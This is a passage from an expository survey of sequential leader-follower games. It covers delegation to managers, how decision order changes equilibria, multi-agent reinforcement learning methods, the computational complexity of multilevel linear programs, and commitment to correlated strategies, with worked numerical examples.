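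Every firm delegates except the one whose manager moves first, and the later a firm's manager moves, the higher its rate. With three firms and the demand used above, the paper's formulas give the following results.

| Position | Profit without managers | Incentive rate | Output with managers | Profit with managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 2/9 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.019 |
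| 3 | 0.016 | 1/3 | 7/18 | 0.022 |

The ranking of profits has reversed, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that it does so for any number of firms. The owners announce their rates before any manager chooses a quantity, so the owner of the last firm can now influence the managers who move before its own. Those managers see that the last manager will produce a lot, so they produce less. Because of their response, a small increase in $a_i$ lowers the price by only $1/2^i$ of that increase, which is little for the last firm. The first manager already takes all the later responses into account, so a positive rate would only move it away from the quantity its owner wants.

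Delegating to managers benefits only the last of the three firms. Total output rises from 7/8 to 17/18, and the firms' combined profit falls by about half. If the managers chose their quantities at the same time, each firm would earn 0.03, which is more than it earns when they choose in turn.

Position in the sequence doesn't determine who has the advantage, because a public commitment made before the sequence starts can outweigh it. For example, if AI agents take turns claiming shared computing capacity, the owner of the last agent might gain by visibly instructing it to claim more than is directly profitable. The instruction has to be visible because, according to a 1991 result by Michael Katz that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite, delegation has no value when rivals can't observe its terms, though later work found that it keeps some value if rivals have a chance of seeing them accurately.

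### Does reordering always move the equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues, whose two-by-two game in the first section had a different outcome for each leader, argue that this is the normal case. Number the agents in the order in which they decide. If choices are continuous and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the allowed range, each agent's choice satisfies a first-order condition:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j}\cdot\frac{dx_j}{dx_i} = 0.$$

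The sum covers the agents below agent $i$, and $dx_j/dx_i$ includes the indirect effects that pass through agents between $i$ and $j$. This gives $n$ equations for the $n$ choices. A different order changes who is below whom, which gives another $n$ equations. An equilibrium that is the same under both orders has to satisfy all $2n$ equations with only $n$ unknowns, which is usually impossible.

The quantity game with two firms shows the argument at work. If firm 1 leads, the conditions are

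$$\tfrac32 q_1 + q_2 = 1, \qquad q_1 + 2q_2 = 1,$$

and if firm 2 leads, they are

$$q_1 + \tfrac32 q_2 = 1, \qquad 2q_1 + q_2 = 1.$$

The first pair of equations gives $q_1 = 1/2$ and $q_2 = 1/4$, while the second pair gives $q_1 = 1/4$ and $q_2 = 1/2$, so no quantities satisfy all four equations.

However, this example shows that a shift in the equilibrium may matter only to the agents who swap places. Total output, the price and the combined profit are the same in both orders.

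The larger weakness is that counting equations only shows what happens in typical games, and some important games aren't typical. Liu and colleagues allow for exceptions when the equations have a special structure. One such structure arises when all the agents share a payoff function $u$. The bottom agent's condition is then $\partial u/\partial x_n = 0$. In the condition for the agent above, the term for the bottom agent's response is multiplied by $\partial u/\partial x_n$, so it vanishes and leaves $\partial u/\partial x_{n-1} = 0$. Repeating this up the hierarchy gives $\partial u/\partial x_i = 0$ for every agent. A different order produces the same equations, so the two orders together give $n$ equations rather than $2n$.

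The same conclusion follows without calculus, and also covers discrete choices. For two agents with a common payoff,

$$\max_{x_1}\max_{x_2} u(x_1,x_2) = \max_{x_2}\max_{x_1} u(x_1,x_2),$$

because both sides are simply the highest value that $u$ can take. The same is true for any number of agents. If several combinations reach that value, different orders may lead to different ones, but the agents receive the same payoff. This assumes that the agents all know the same things about the situation, see the choices above them, and optimise perfectly.

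A two-player game with private payoffs, which several of the studies below use as a test, behaves differently.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 5 | −10, −5 | −8, 4 |
| Centre | −5, −10 | −5, 0 | −15, −5 |
| Bottom | 5, 0 | −10, −5 | −10, 5 |

If the row player leads, it commits to Top and the outcome is (0, 5). If the column player leads, it commits to Right and the outcome is (−8, 4). Both players are better off when the row player leads, so the order matters when designing this interaction.

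When the players disagree about who should lead, choosing an order also means choosing whose payoff to favour. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a couple who want to go out together but prefer different shows. Whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. Over many evenings, alternating the lead maximises the lower of the two totals. For more complicated games, they train a mediator to keep track of past rewards and pick the leader at each step so as to raise the return of the worst-off agent.

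Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024), in *Who Plays First?*, instead look for the order that minimises the total cost. In their main example, an air traffic controller decides the order in which eight aircraft on collision courses commit to their paths. Each aircraft has its own costs, such as delay. There are 40,320 possible orders, so their algorithm rules out whole groups of them without trying each one. It consistently achieved a lower total cost than the alternatives they tested, including first come, first served.

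### Learning to decide in sequence

Backward induction requires every agent's payoff function, which is rarely known in a complex environment. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. An agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation) to make better actions more likely.

In most multi-agent methods, all agents act at once. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023) presents STEP, a method in which agents act in a fixed order at every time step. Each agent's policy takes as input the current situation and the actions of the agents above it. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward and treats the agents below it as part of its environment. If they respond to an action in a way that lowers the agent's reward,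 the agent learns to take that action less often.

This only approximates backward induction, because a leader's rewards during training depend on its followers' current behavior, which may be far from their best responses.

STEP also has to work when agents can't communicate after training. It trains one network that generates each agent's policy from that agent's place in the order. During execution, each agent always takes its most likely action, so an agent lower down can work out what those above will do. This requires all the agents to see the same state of the environment.

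*Sequential Asynchronous Action Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction with a method called STEER. It uses a transformer to generate each agent's action from the actions of the agents above it, much as most language models use one to generate each word from the words before it. The agents can have private observations, and their policies can be trained in parallel. But STEER needs central control to run, unless separate networks are then trained to imitate it.

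Both methods did well in small games where the equilibrium is known. One was a version of the shared-payoff game from the first section, where the best outcome is worth 10 and players who miss it may incur a penalty. With a penalty of 100, STEP found the best outcome in 93% of 100 trials, and STEER found it in all 100. Three methods without this Stackelberg design never found it, because they settled on the safe equilibrium worth 2. With a penalty of 1,000, STEP's success rate fell to 44% and STEER's to 72%. In the private-payoff game above, with the row player leading, both methods reached (0, 5) in nearly every trial.

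Neither method chooses the order. Zhang and colleagues tried STEER with three different orders in a simulated football task and found very little difference. The players shared a reward, so the theory predicts this result.

### Learning the order itself

Liu and colleagues got a different result with simulated robots. They tested HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Walker2d, which must balance as it moves. Several agents control the joints of one robot. To keep the number of orders manageable, they divided six joints into either two groups of three, which gives two possible orders, or three groups of two, which gives six. They trained each order separately, using both STEP and their own method, and scores varied widely across orders. With STEP, one order scored about 1,200 on one of the tasks, far below the others.

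Their proposed solution, Hierarchical Priority Adjustment (HPA), learns which order to use in which situation. It has two layers.

- The upper policy looks at the state of the robot and selects an order. It works on a slower time scale than the agents, and a second learned function decides whether to keep the current order or pick a new one.
- The lower policies choose the joint movements in the selected order. They use an existing method, HAPPO, with the actions of the earlier agents as an extra input.

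The lower policies receive the environment's reward plus an extra reward, which is the upper policy's estimate of how much better the selected order is than its average choice. This extra reward is spread evenly over the steps until the next selection.

Liu and colleagues compared HPA with STEP and three methods in which the agents act at once. The mean rewards were as follows.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 2 groups | HalfCheetah, 3 groups | Walker2d, 2 groups | Walker2d, 3 groups |
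|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 5,176 | 5,345 | 4,532 | 4,232 |
| HAPPO | 4,502 | 5,100 | 3,461 | 3,785 |
| STEP | 4,394 | 3,898 | 2,845 | 3,451 |
| HATRPO | 3,853 | 2,727 | 3,089 | 3,142 |
| MAPPO | 2,980 | 1,903 | 2,971 | 2,673 |

HPA beat HAPPO, the next best method, by 5% to 31%. The gains were larger on Walker2d, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the need to change the order as the robot regains its balance. HAPPO also beat STEP on all four tasks, so having the agents decide in sequence was not an advantage in itself.

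All the agents in these tasks share one reward. If they optimised perfectly with the same information, every order would reach the same best value, and switching between orders couldn't improve on it. The argument about $2n$ equations therefore can't explain why the scores differ. Some orders must make it easier for imperfect learners to find good behaviour, or give them better information.

What the agents learn can easily depend on the order of decisions. They improve their policies in small steps and may get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. The order determines which agents adapt to which, so two orders can lead to different solutions even when both have the same best solution.

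Even when agents share a payoff, the order of their decisions can matter if they see different things, because a later agent can learn from an earlier agent's action. Suppose a team earns 1 if two agents both correctly name the face showing on a coin, and only one of them can see it. If that agent goes first, the other copies it and the team always earns 1. If the other goes first, it has to guess, and the team earns 1/2 on average. HPA's lower policies act on local observations, so learning from earlier actions may account for part of the gain.

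*PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method based on this idea. In its football example, a player with a clear shot first decides to shoot, and the teammate with the ball then decides to pass. The method scores how important each agent's observation is and draws the agents one at a time, so that those with higher scores are more likely to decide first. It outperformed methods in which agents decide in a fixed order or simultaneously in football, a combat game and robot control, all with shared rewards. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) describes a related design in which the first agent is fixed and the network predicts which agent should go next. This work suggests that an orchestrator whose subagents share a goal should start with the subagent that knows most about what the others need.

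It is harder to say how much of HPA's gain comes from choosing good orders. On HalfCheetah with two groups, HPA clearly beat the default order, and it used each of the two orders about half the time, even though one was worse when used throughout. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the best order depends on posture. But HPA's agents also received the extra reward, which could help them learn regardless of the order. Switching orders at random while keeping an extra reward of similar size would help separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues compare HPA only with fixed orders and other methods.

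## How hard are these games in the worst case?

When all the options in a game can be listed, backward induction is a matter of comparing numbers. Suppose each of $k$ agents has $m$ actions. The game then has $m^k$ outcomes, one for each sequence of actions. The bottom agent faces a choice after each of the $m^{k-1}$ sequences of earlier actions, and picking the best of $m$ options takes $m-1$ comparisons. Adding up all the levels gives

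$$(m-1)\left(m^{k-1} + \dots + m + 1\right) = m^k - 1$$

comparisons, ignoring ties. Three levels with ten actions each need 999 comparisons, while ten levels need about ten billion.

This still counts as fast in complexity theory, which measures running time against the length of the game's description. A description that lists every payoff has $m^k$ entries, so the running time is proportional to that length.

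But many games have much shorter descriptions. An orchestrator that decides which of 40 tools to enable has about a trillion actions, but a list of 40 costs and a few constraints may fully describe its problem. A $k$-level linear program, in which every agent has a linear objective and linear constraints, has infinitely many possible outcomes, but a few tables of coefficients describe it. Listing the outcomes of such games is hopeless, so it matters whether a faster method exists.

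### P, NP and the rungs above

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Linear programming with a single agent belongs to P. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

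$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b).$$

Setting $a$ to true and $b$ to false satisfies the formula, and this is quick to check. But no known algorithm quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every formula that has one. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP differ.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class has a fast translation into it. If it also belongs to the class, it is complete for that class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

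Now suppose a principal sets $a$, and an orchestrator then sets $b$ to make the formula false. The principal needs to know whether some $a$ makes the formula true for every $b$. Here none does, because the orchestrator can always set $b$ equal to $a$. Even when the answer is "yes", a value of $a$ is no longer enough to prove it, since checking that value means considering every $b$. With 40 variables in place of $b$, that could again mean a trillion cases.

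The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. NP is rung 1, with a single "there is". Rung 2 has the form "there is … for all", and rung 3 adds another "there is". Each rung has a mirror class that starts with "for all"; the mirror of NP is coNP. A complete problem for rung $j$ is to decide whether a formula with $j$ alternating blocks of choices is true. Researchers generally assume, without proof, that every rung contains problems that the rung below doesn't.

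### How a linear game encodes a formula

Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that a $k$-level linear program can encode any formula with $k-1$ alternating blocks of quantifiers. The followers make it possible to represent two-valued logical variables even though the agents choose from a continuous range.

A simple version with two levels works as follows. The leader chooses a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each logical variable, and a number $t$ between 0 and 1 for the truth of the whole formula. Each clause becomes a linear constraint. For the formula above, the constraints are

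$$t \le a + b, \qquad t \le (1-a) + (1-b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, $t$ can reach 1 only when both clauses are true. But if fractions are allowed, the leader can set every variable to one half, which allows $t = 1$ for any formula whose clauses each have at least two parts, even one that no assignment satisfies.

The follower prevents this. For each $s_i$, it makes a number $v_i$ as large as it can, subject to $v_i \le s_i$ and $v_i \le 1 - s_i$. Its best response is $v_i = \min\{s_i,\, 1-s_i\}$, which is 0 only if $s_i$ is a whole number. The leader minimises

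$$1 - t + 2\,(v_1 + \dots + v_n).$$

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the leader can choose it and get a cost of 0. Otherwise, the leader's cost is at least 1. To see this, let $V$ be the sum of the $v_i$. Rounding every $s_i$ to the nearest whole number changes the right-hand side of each constraint by at most $V$. After rounding, at least one clause is false, so the right-hand side of its constraint is 0. That side was therefore at most $V$ before rounding, so $t \le V$ and the leader's cost is at least $1 - V + 2V \ge 1$.

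So anyone who could quickly compute the leader's best cost could also quickly decide satisfiability. An ordinary linear program can't encode satisfiability this way, because a single agent controlling the $v_i$ would set them to 0.

Jeroslow's full construction, as Sugishita and Carvalho describe it, gives one block of variables to each agent from level 1 to level $k-1$. These agents alternately want the formula to be true and false, so their choices act as "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. The bottom agent, at level $k$, has no block and again discourages fractions. If a higher agent chooses a fraction, the optimal responses below impose a penalty of 2, which is more than it could gain. If it chooses whole numbers, the agents below are indifferent to the penalty variable, and optimistic tie-breaking sets that variable to 0. The top agent's best cost is then 0 if the formula is true and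 1 if it is false.

Charles Blair gave another proof in 1992, based on the knapsack problem of packing items into a limited space. Blair's games need exponentially large coefficients, but Jeroslow's also work with small whole numbers, so the difficulty doesn't come from large numbers. The games can also be hard when the players' motives are simple or the leader has little power. Sugishita and Carvalho cite results that the two-level problem stays NP-hard when the leader and the follower have exactly opposite objectives, and also when the leader controls only one number.

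### One rung for each level

Jeroslow's result left open whether these games could be harder still. Christoph Buchheim settled the two-level case in 2023 by proving that it belongs to NP. In *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming*, published in May 2026, Sugishita and Carvalho settled the remaining cases. They proved that for every fixed $k$, deciding whether the top agent can reach a given value is complete for rung $k-1$, so each additional level raises the problem by exactly one rung.

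Proving the upper bound first requires showing that a "yes" answer always has a short proof. The natural proof is a list of everyone's choices, but in principle that list might need irrational numbers, which can't be written out in finitely many digits. This happens with Nash equilibria too, as in a three-player game John Nash described whose only equilibrium uses irrational probabilities.

Sugishita and Carvalho rule this out by working up from the bottom agent, whose lowest cost is a piecewise linear function of the choices above it. For the next agent up, a set of choices is feasible if it satisfies the linear constraints and the bottom agent's cost is no higher than that minimum. The feasible choices therefore form a union of polyhedra (regions with flat faces), possibly with some faces missing. Minimising a linear cost over such a union gives another piecewise linear function, so the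 same argument works one level higher. The coefficients get longer at each step, but only polynomially. So if any solution reaches the target value, one with reasonably short fractions does too.

Checking a proposed solution means confirming that it satisfies the top agent's constraints and reaches the target, and that the lower agents' choices are optimal given $x_1$. The second check is a "for all" question about a game with one level fewer, since every alternative must be no better for level 2. Repeating the argument down the hierarchy gives one quantifier alternation per level.

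Buchheim suggested that the method for two levels would extend to more, but Sugishita and Carvalho found a three-level game where a direct extension gives the wrong answer. The bottom agent minimises $x_3$, subject to $x_3 \ge x_2 - 1$ and $x_3 \ge 0$. The middle agent wants $x_3$ to be large and can always increase it by raising $x_2$ further, so it has no best choice. Buchheim's method involves guessing which constraints determine the bottom agent's response and adding the conditions under which the guess is right. One guess is $x_3 = 0$, which is right when $x_2 \le 1$. Adding that condition stops the middle agent from raising $x_2$ above 1, so the game now appears to have a solution. With two levels, adding such a condition doesn't cause this error, because there is no middle agent whose alternatives it could remove.

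Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to give a task to a particular subagent, raise the difficulty by one rung. If some variables must be 0 or 1, the $k$-level problem is complete for rung $k$. This is because, as in Jeroslow's construction, an extra agent at the bottom can check whether these variables take fractional values, which turns the game into a continuous one with $k+1$ levels.

All these results are for a fixed number of levels. If the number of levels can grow with the input, the problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. When every choice is 0 or 1, the problem is also in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete. Sugishita and Carvalho leave open whether the problem with continuous choices is in PSPACE, because their bound on the length of solutions holds only for a fixed number of levels.

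### Feasibility and the existence of an optimum

In *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming*, Sugishita and Carvalho ask two more basic questions. Does any set of choices satisfy the constraints while every agent below the top responds optimally? If so, is there a best one for the top agent? The answers depend on whether the game has linking constraints, which involve the choices of agents further down, and on whether every variable has an upper and a lower bound.

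| Question | Levels | Linking, no bounds | Linking, bounds | No linking, no bounds | No linking, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the top agent reach a given value? | 2 | NP | NP | NP | NP |
| | 3 | rung 2 | rung 2 | rung 2 | rung 2 |
| | 4 | rung 3 | rung 3 | rung 3 | rung 3 |
| | 5 or more | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ |
| Is there a feasible solution? | 2 | NP | NP | P | P |
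| | 3 | rung 2 | rung 2 | coNP | P |
| | 4 | rung 3 | rung 3 | mirror of rung 2, or harder | P |
| | 5 or more | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ | rung $k-1$ |
| Is there an optimal solution? | 2 | NP plus coNP | NP | coNP | P |
| | 3 | rung 2, repeated | rung 2, repeated | mirror of rung 2 | P |
| | 4 | rung 3, repeated | rung 3, repeated | rung 3, repeated | rung 3, repeated |
| | 5 or more | rung $k-1$, repeated | rung $k-1$, repeated | rung $k-1$, repeated | rung $k-1$, repeated |

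Each problem is complete for the class shown, except where the entry is P or is marked "or harder". "NP plus coNP" means the problem combines one question of each kind, asking whether a solution exists and whether the top agent's cost has a lower limit. "Repeated" means a fast algorithm could solve the problem if it could get answers to a polynomial number of questions from that rung, with each question depending on the earlier answers.

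In the last column, the complexity of checking feasibility jumps from P with four levels to rung 4 with five. Without linking constraints, all the constraints can move down to the bottom agent's problem. With up to four levels, the agents from level 2 down form a game with at most three levels, which always has an optimum if the variables are bounded and some choice satisfies the constraints. So the whole game is feasible whenever some values of the variables satisfy the constraints, which a single linear program can check.

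In a five-level game, the agents from level 2 down form a four-level game, and level 2 may have no best choice, as in the earlier four-level example. The top agent must therefore find a choice for which level 2 has a best response. Sugishita and Carvalho build five-level games in which the top agent has such a choice exactly when a given formula with four alternating blocks is true.

Deciding whether an optimum exists becomes hard one level earlier, between three levels and four, because four is the fewest levels at which a game can be feasible and still lack an optimum. To prove hardness, Sugishita and Carvalho combine the four-level example with Jeroslow's construction. The top agent chooses a string of 0s and 1s, aiming first to make the formula true and then to make the string the largest possible binary number. The reward for a 1 in the last digit comes through the four-level example,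 so the top agent can get as close as it likes to the full reward but never collect it. The game therefore lacks an optimum exactly when the formula can be made true and the largest string that makes it true ends in 1. Finding that last digit seems to require a series of questions, first whether any string that makes the formula true starts with 1, then what the second digit can be, and so on.

In a two-level game with bounds and no linking constraints, both existence questions are in P, but deciding whether the top agent can reach a given value is NP-complete. Sugishita and Carvalho show how to compute the best value by binary search, repeatedly asking whether the top agent can reach the middle of a range and then halving the range. The optimal value has a limited number of digits, so a polynomial number of questions is enough. Computing the choices that achieve it may take more work. One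 could fix the top agent's variables one at a time, but the coefficients may grow at each step, and it isn't known whether this stays polynomial when the top agent has many variables.

The table also shows that linking constraints can't always be removed quickly by reformulating the game. In a two-level game, a fast method for removing them without changing feasibility would turn an NP-complete problem into one in P, so no such method exists unless P equals NP. With five or more levels, feasibility is equally hard with and without linking constraints, and such a method does exist, although it may change the optimal value.

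### What this means for ordinary games

A completeness result concerns the worst case. If the rungs are distinct, no algorithm is fast on every game of the given kind, but the games that take long to solve may be rare or unusual. Depth alone doesn't make a game hard, since the payment chain from earlier has a simple formula for any number of levels. Small games are also easy. Three agents who each make two yes-or-no choices can produce only 64 outcomes.

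The hard games in these proofs are also unlike most delegation. In them, agents on neighbouring levels have opposite objectives, and the outcome depends on a logical puzzle with many variables. When all agents have the same objective, the levels merge into a single linear program, which is easy to solve. Most delegation probably falls between these extremes, and Sugishita and Carvalho don't examine whether partly shared goals make a game easier.

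A problem's place in the polynomial hierarchy still affects which method to choose. A two-level linear program can be translated into a single problem for a standard solver that handles yes-or-no variables. With three levels, no such translation of polynomial length exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so an exact method may have to call the solver many times.

Hardness also makes the equilibrium less believable as a prediction. In a four-level game, the agent at level 2 must solve a three-level problem to respond optimally. If the modeller's computer can't solve that problem, we have little reason to expect an orchestrating agent to solve it, unless the instance is easy.

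### Committing to probabilities

A leader who can randomise has infinitely many possible commitments, even in a finite game. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that finding the best one is still easy when there is only one follower. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) describes the method. For each of the follower's actions, a linear program finds the leader's best probabilities among those that make that action a best response. The leader then picks the best of these solutions.

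In the first section's table game, the method gives the same answer as before, which is to play Top with probability 1/3. Left is a best response when that probability is at least 1/3, and within that range the row player does best at exactly 1/3, with an expected payoff of about 66.7. Right is a best response when the probability is at most 1/3, and the row player's expected payoff is then at most 20.

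Commitment helps the leader and also makes the computation easier. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) contrasts this method with finding a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which is PPAD-hard even with two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no fast general algorithm for them is known.

When two players move repeatedly, the difficulty again depends on how the game is described. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) reports results by Joshua Letchford and Conitzer on a leader that commits at the start to its behaviour throughout the game. If the game is written as a tree, finding the best commitment to probabilities over actions takes polynomial time. If different histories can lead to the same position and the description lists that position only once, the problem is NP-hard. Finding the best commitment to definite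 actions takes polynomial time in both forms.

The easy method no longer works with a third level, even for a game given as a full table of payoffs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the first player's best commitment is NP-hard when three players commit to probabilities one after another. The bottom agent's expected payoff then depends on the top agent's probabilities multiplied by the middle agent's, so the conditions on the bottom agent's response are no longer linear. If the players commit to definite actions instead, backward induction solves the same table quickly.

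Two followers on the same level cause a different difficulty, because the leader has to predict which Nash equilibrium they will play. Even if they play the one the leader likes best, Conitzer and Korzhyk note that finding it is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close to its value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, also let the leader promise payments that depend on the outcome. They find that with two followers the problem is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action, so the difficulty lies in the followers' game.

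*Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) shows how this can affect the leader's decision. The proof uses a game between two followers that always has one equilibrium of little value and has others only if a given formula is satisfiable. The leader's best action depends on whether those other equilibria exist, so even deciding whether the leader ever uses a particular action is NP-hard.

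The problem can be harder in the pessimistic version, where the followers settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) study this version in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, assuming that the followers do not randomise. The problem is NP-hard with two followers, and with three or more, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a polynomial approximation factor unless P equals NP. In the optimistic version, where the followers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader, the hardness comes from followers who randomise. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) identifies two classes of games, built from games between pairs of players, in which both versions can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of followers.

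The leader can also avoid the hard problem by coordinating the followers itself. Conitzer and Korzhyk let it commit to a probability for each combination of everyone's actions, draw one combination, and privately tell each follower its part. Following the recommendation must be optimal for each follower, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. These conditions are linear, so one linear program finds the best commitment, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. (The table itself grows exponentially with the number of players.)

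In their example, the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come out at one of two open places. The lion comes out only if it is certain to meet nobody, and a photographer leaves home only if the chance of finding the lion is at least one half. The manager tosses a coin to choose her own place and privately sends the lion to the other. The photographer knows the rule but not the result of the toss, so the chance of finding the lion is exactly one half and staying home is as good as going out. The manager gets a payoff of 1 every time.

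Without private messages, the photographer can get only 1/2. If she randomises where she goes, the lion can't be sure of avoiding her, so it hides. If she commits to one place, the lion can safely use the other only if it comes out at most half the time, since otherwise she would go there.

An orchestrating agent that sends each subagent a separate instruction could use the same approach if the subagents know the rule it uses to choose the instructions and can't read each other's.

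Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, in *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*, extend correlated commitment to several leaders, each of whom may withdraw from the joint commitment and become a follower. For many kinds of games, including those given as a payoff table, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best arrangement from which no leader wants to withdraw. Leaders might also require that, after any withdrawals, those who remain still want to stay. Finding some such arrangement is still easy, but finding the best one is intractable.

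## Which structures and methods make them tractable?

The hard games in the previous section rely on inequality constraints, which produce responses with kinks, such as $\min\{s,\,1-s\}$, and each further level can add more kinks. If every agent has a quadratic cost and all constraints are linear equations, the responses are straight lines and backward induction stays easy with any number of levels. Other games generally require an approximation or a search that may stop at a local solution.

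### Quadratic costs and linear responses

Suppose a principal sets a target $x_1$ for some piece of work, an orchestrator passes on a target $x_2$, and a worker produces $x_3$. Their costs are

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= (x_3-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{16}x_1^2,\\ c_2 &= (x_2-x_1)^2 + 4x_3^2,\\ c_3 &= (x_3-x_2)^2 + x_3^2. \end{aligned}$$

The principal aims for an output of 1, but a higher target makes it reserve more resources. The orchestrator aims to pass on the target it received but is penalized for what the worker uses. The worker is penalized both for missing its target and for working.

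The worker's best response is $x_3 = x_2/2$. Substituting this into the orchestrator's cost gives $(x_2-x_1)^2 + x_2^2$, so the orchestrator chooses $x_2 = x_1/2$. The principal's cost is then $(x_1/4-1)^2 + x_1^2/16$, which is lowest at $x_1 = 2$. The principal asks for 2, the orchestrator passes on 1, and the worker produces 1/2.

The same steps work for any number of levels. A quadratic cost stays quadratic after we substitute in a linear response, and the choice that minimizes a strictly convex quadratic is a linear function of the choices made at higher levels, plus a constant. If each agent makes many choices, the slopes become matrices, and each level requires solving one system of linear equations.

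Linear equality constraints change little, because each one lets us eliminate a variable. For example, the worker might have to divide $x_2$ hours between producing and checking, so that $x_3 + y_3 = x_2$, at a cost of $x_3^2 + y_3^2$. Replacing $y_3$ with $x_2 - x_3$ gives the cost $c_3$ above.

Each agent's cost has to be strictly convex after the responses of the agents below it are substituted in, so a quadratic cost is not enough on its own. For example, if the orchestrator valued output and had the cost $(x_2-x_1)^2 - 8x_3^2$, substituting for $x_3$ would give $-x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2 + x_1^2$, and the orchestrator would raise its target without limit.

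### Why depth brings in higher derivatives

Now add $x_3^4/2$ to the worker's cost, so that large amounts of work become especially unpleasant. The worker's first-order condition is

$$x_2 = 2x_3 + x_3^3.$$

The output that solves it, $r(x_2)$, has slope $r' = 1/(2+3x_3^2)$, which falls as output rises, so the response is now a curve.

The orchestrator minimises $(x_2-x_1)^2 + 4r(x_2)^2$, which gives the condition

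$$x_2 - x_1 + 4\,r\,r' = 0.$$

The principal has to know how $x_2$ changes with $x_1$. Differentiating the orchestrator's condition gives

$$\frac{dx_2}{dx_1} = \frac{1}{1 + 4\,(r'^2 + r\,r'')},$$

and the principal's own condition is

$$\frac{x_1}{8} + 2\,(r-1)\,r'\,\frac{dx_2}{dx_1} = 0.$$

The principal's condition therefore contains $r''$, the second derivative of the worker's response. A fourth agent above the principal would have to differentiate this condition again, which would bring in $r'''$. With $k$ levels, the top agent's condition contains derivatives of the bottom agent's response up to order $k-1$. In the quadratic case, all derivatives of order two and higher are zero, so extra levels add little work.

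The slope of a response already depends on second derivatives of the follower's cost, so the order is one higher when we count derivatives of costs instead of responses. *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente, 2025) derives the full formula for three levels, which contains third derivatives of the bottom agent's cost. Higher derivatives quickly become too numerous to handle. A cost that depends on 100 variables has 10,000 second derivatives, a million third derivatives and 100 million fourth derivatives, though many are duplicates.

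### Dropping the higher derivatives

Khan and colleagues avoid this growth by keeping only the first derivative of each response. Their method applies to tree-shaped hierarchies and starts from a guess at everyone's choices.

1. For each agent without followers, write down the first-order conditions for its best choice, including its equality constraints.
2. Work out how the solution of these conditions shifts when the choices above shift slightly. This gives a linear approximation of the agent's response near the current guess.
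3. Insert that linear response into the problem of the agent above and write down its first-order conditions, which contain the slope of the response below.
4. Find the slope of this agent's own response in the same way, treating the slope below as constant. This is where the higher derivatives drop out. Repeat up to the top of each tree.
5. Combine all the agents' conditions, including those on separate branches, into one system of equations.
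6. Take a step towards solving the system and start again from the new guess.

Step 6 is a version of Newton's method, which solves a linear approximation of the equations. Khan and colleagues call their version inexact because the approximation leaves out the higher derivatives too.

Applying the shortcut to the chain above means setting $r''$ to zero in the formula for $dx_2/dx_1$.

| | Principal's target | Orchestrator's target | Output | Principal's cost |
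|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.06 | 1.29 | 0.56 | 0.458 |
| Without $r''$ | 1.87 | 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.463 |

The principal asks for about 9% less than it should, but its cost rises by only about 1%. (Output is higher than in the quadratic chain because the worker's response is flatter. The orchestrator saves less by lowering the target, so it passes on more of it.)

Khan and colleagues prove that their iteration converges if its approximation to the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the combined equations, is accurate enough and the exact Jacobian changes gradually. The approximation is accurate enough if $D\delta < 1$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the inverse of the approximate Jacobian and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the difference between the approximate and exact Jacobians. Under these conditions, each iteration far from a solution reduces the error in the equations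 by at least a fixed amount. Close to a solution, each iteration multiplies the error by at most $(1+D\delta)/2$, so if $D\delta = 0.2$, the error falls by at least 40% per iteration.

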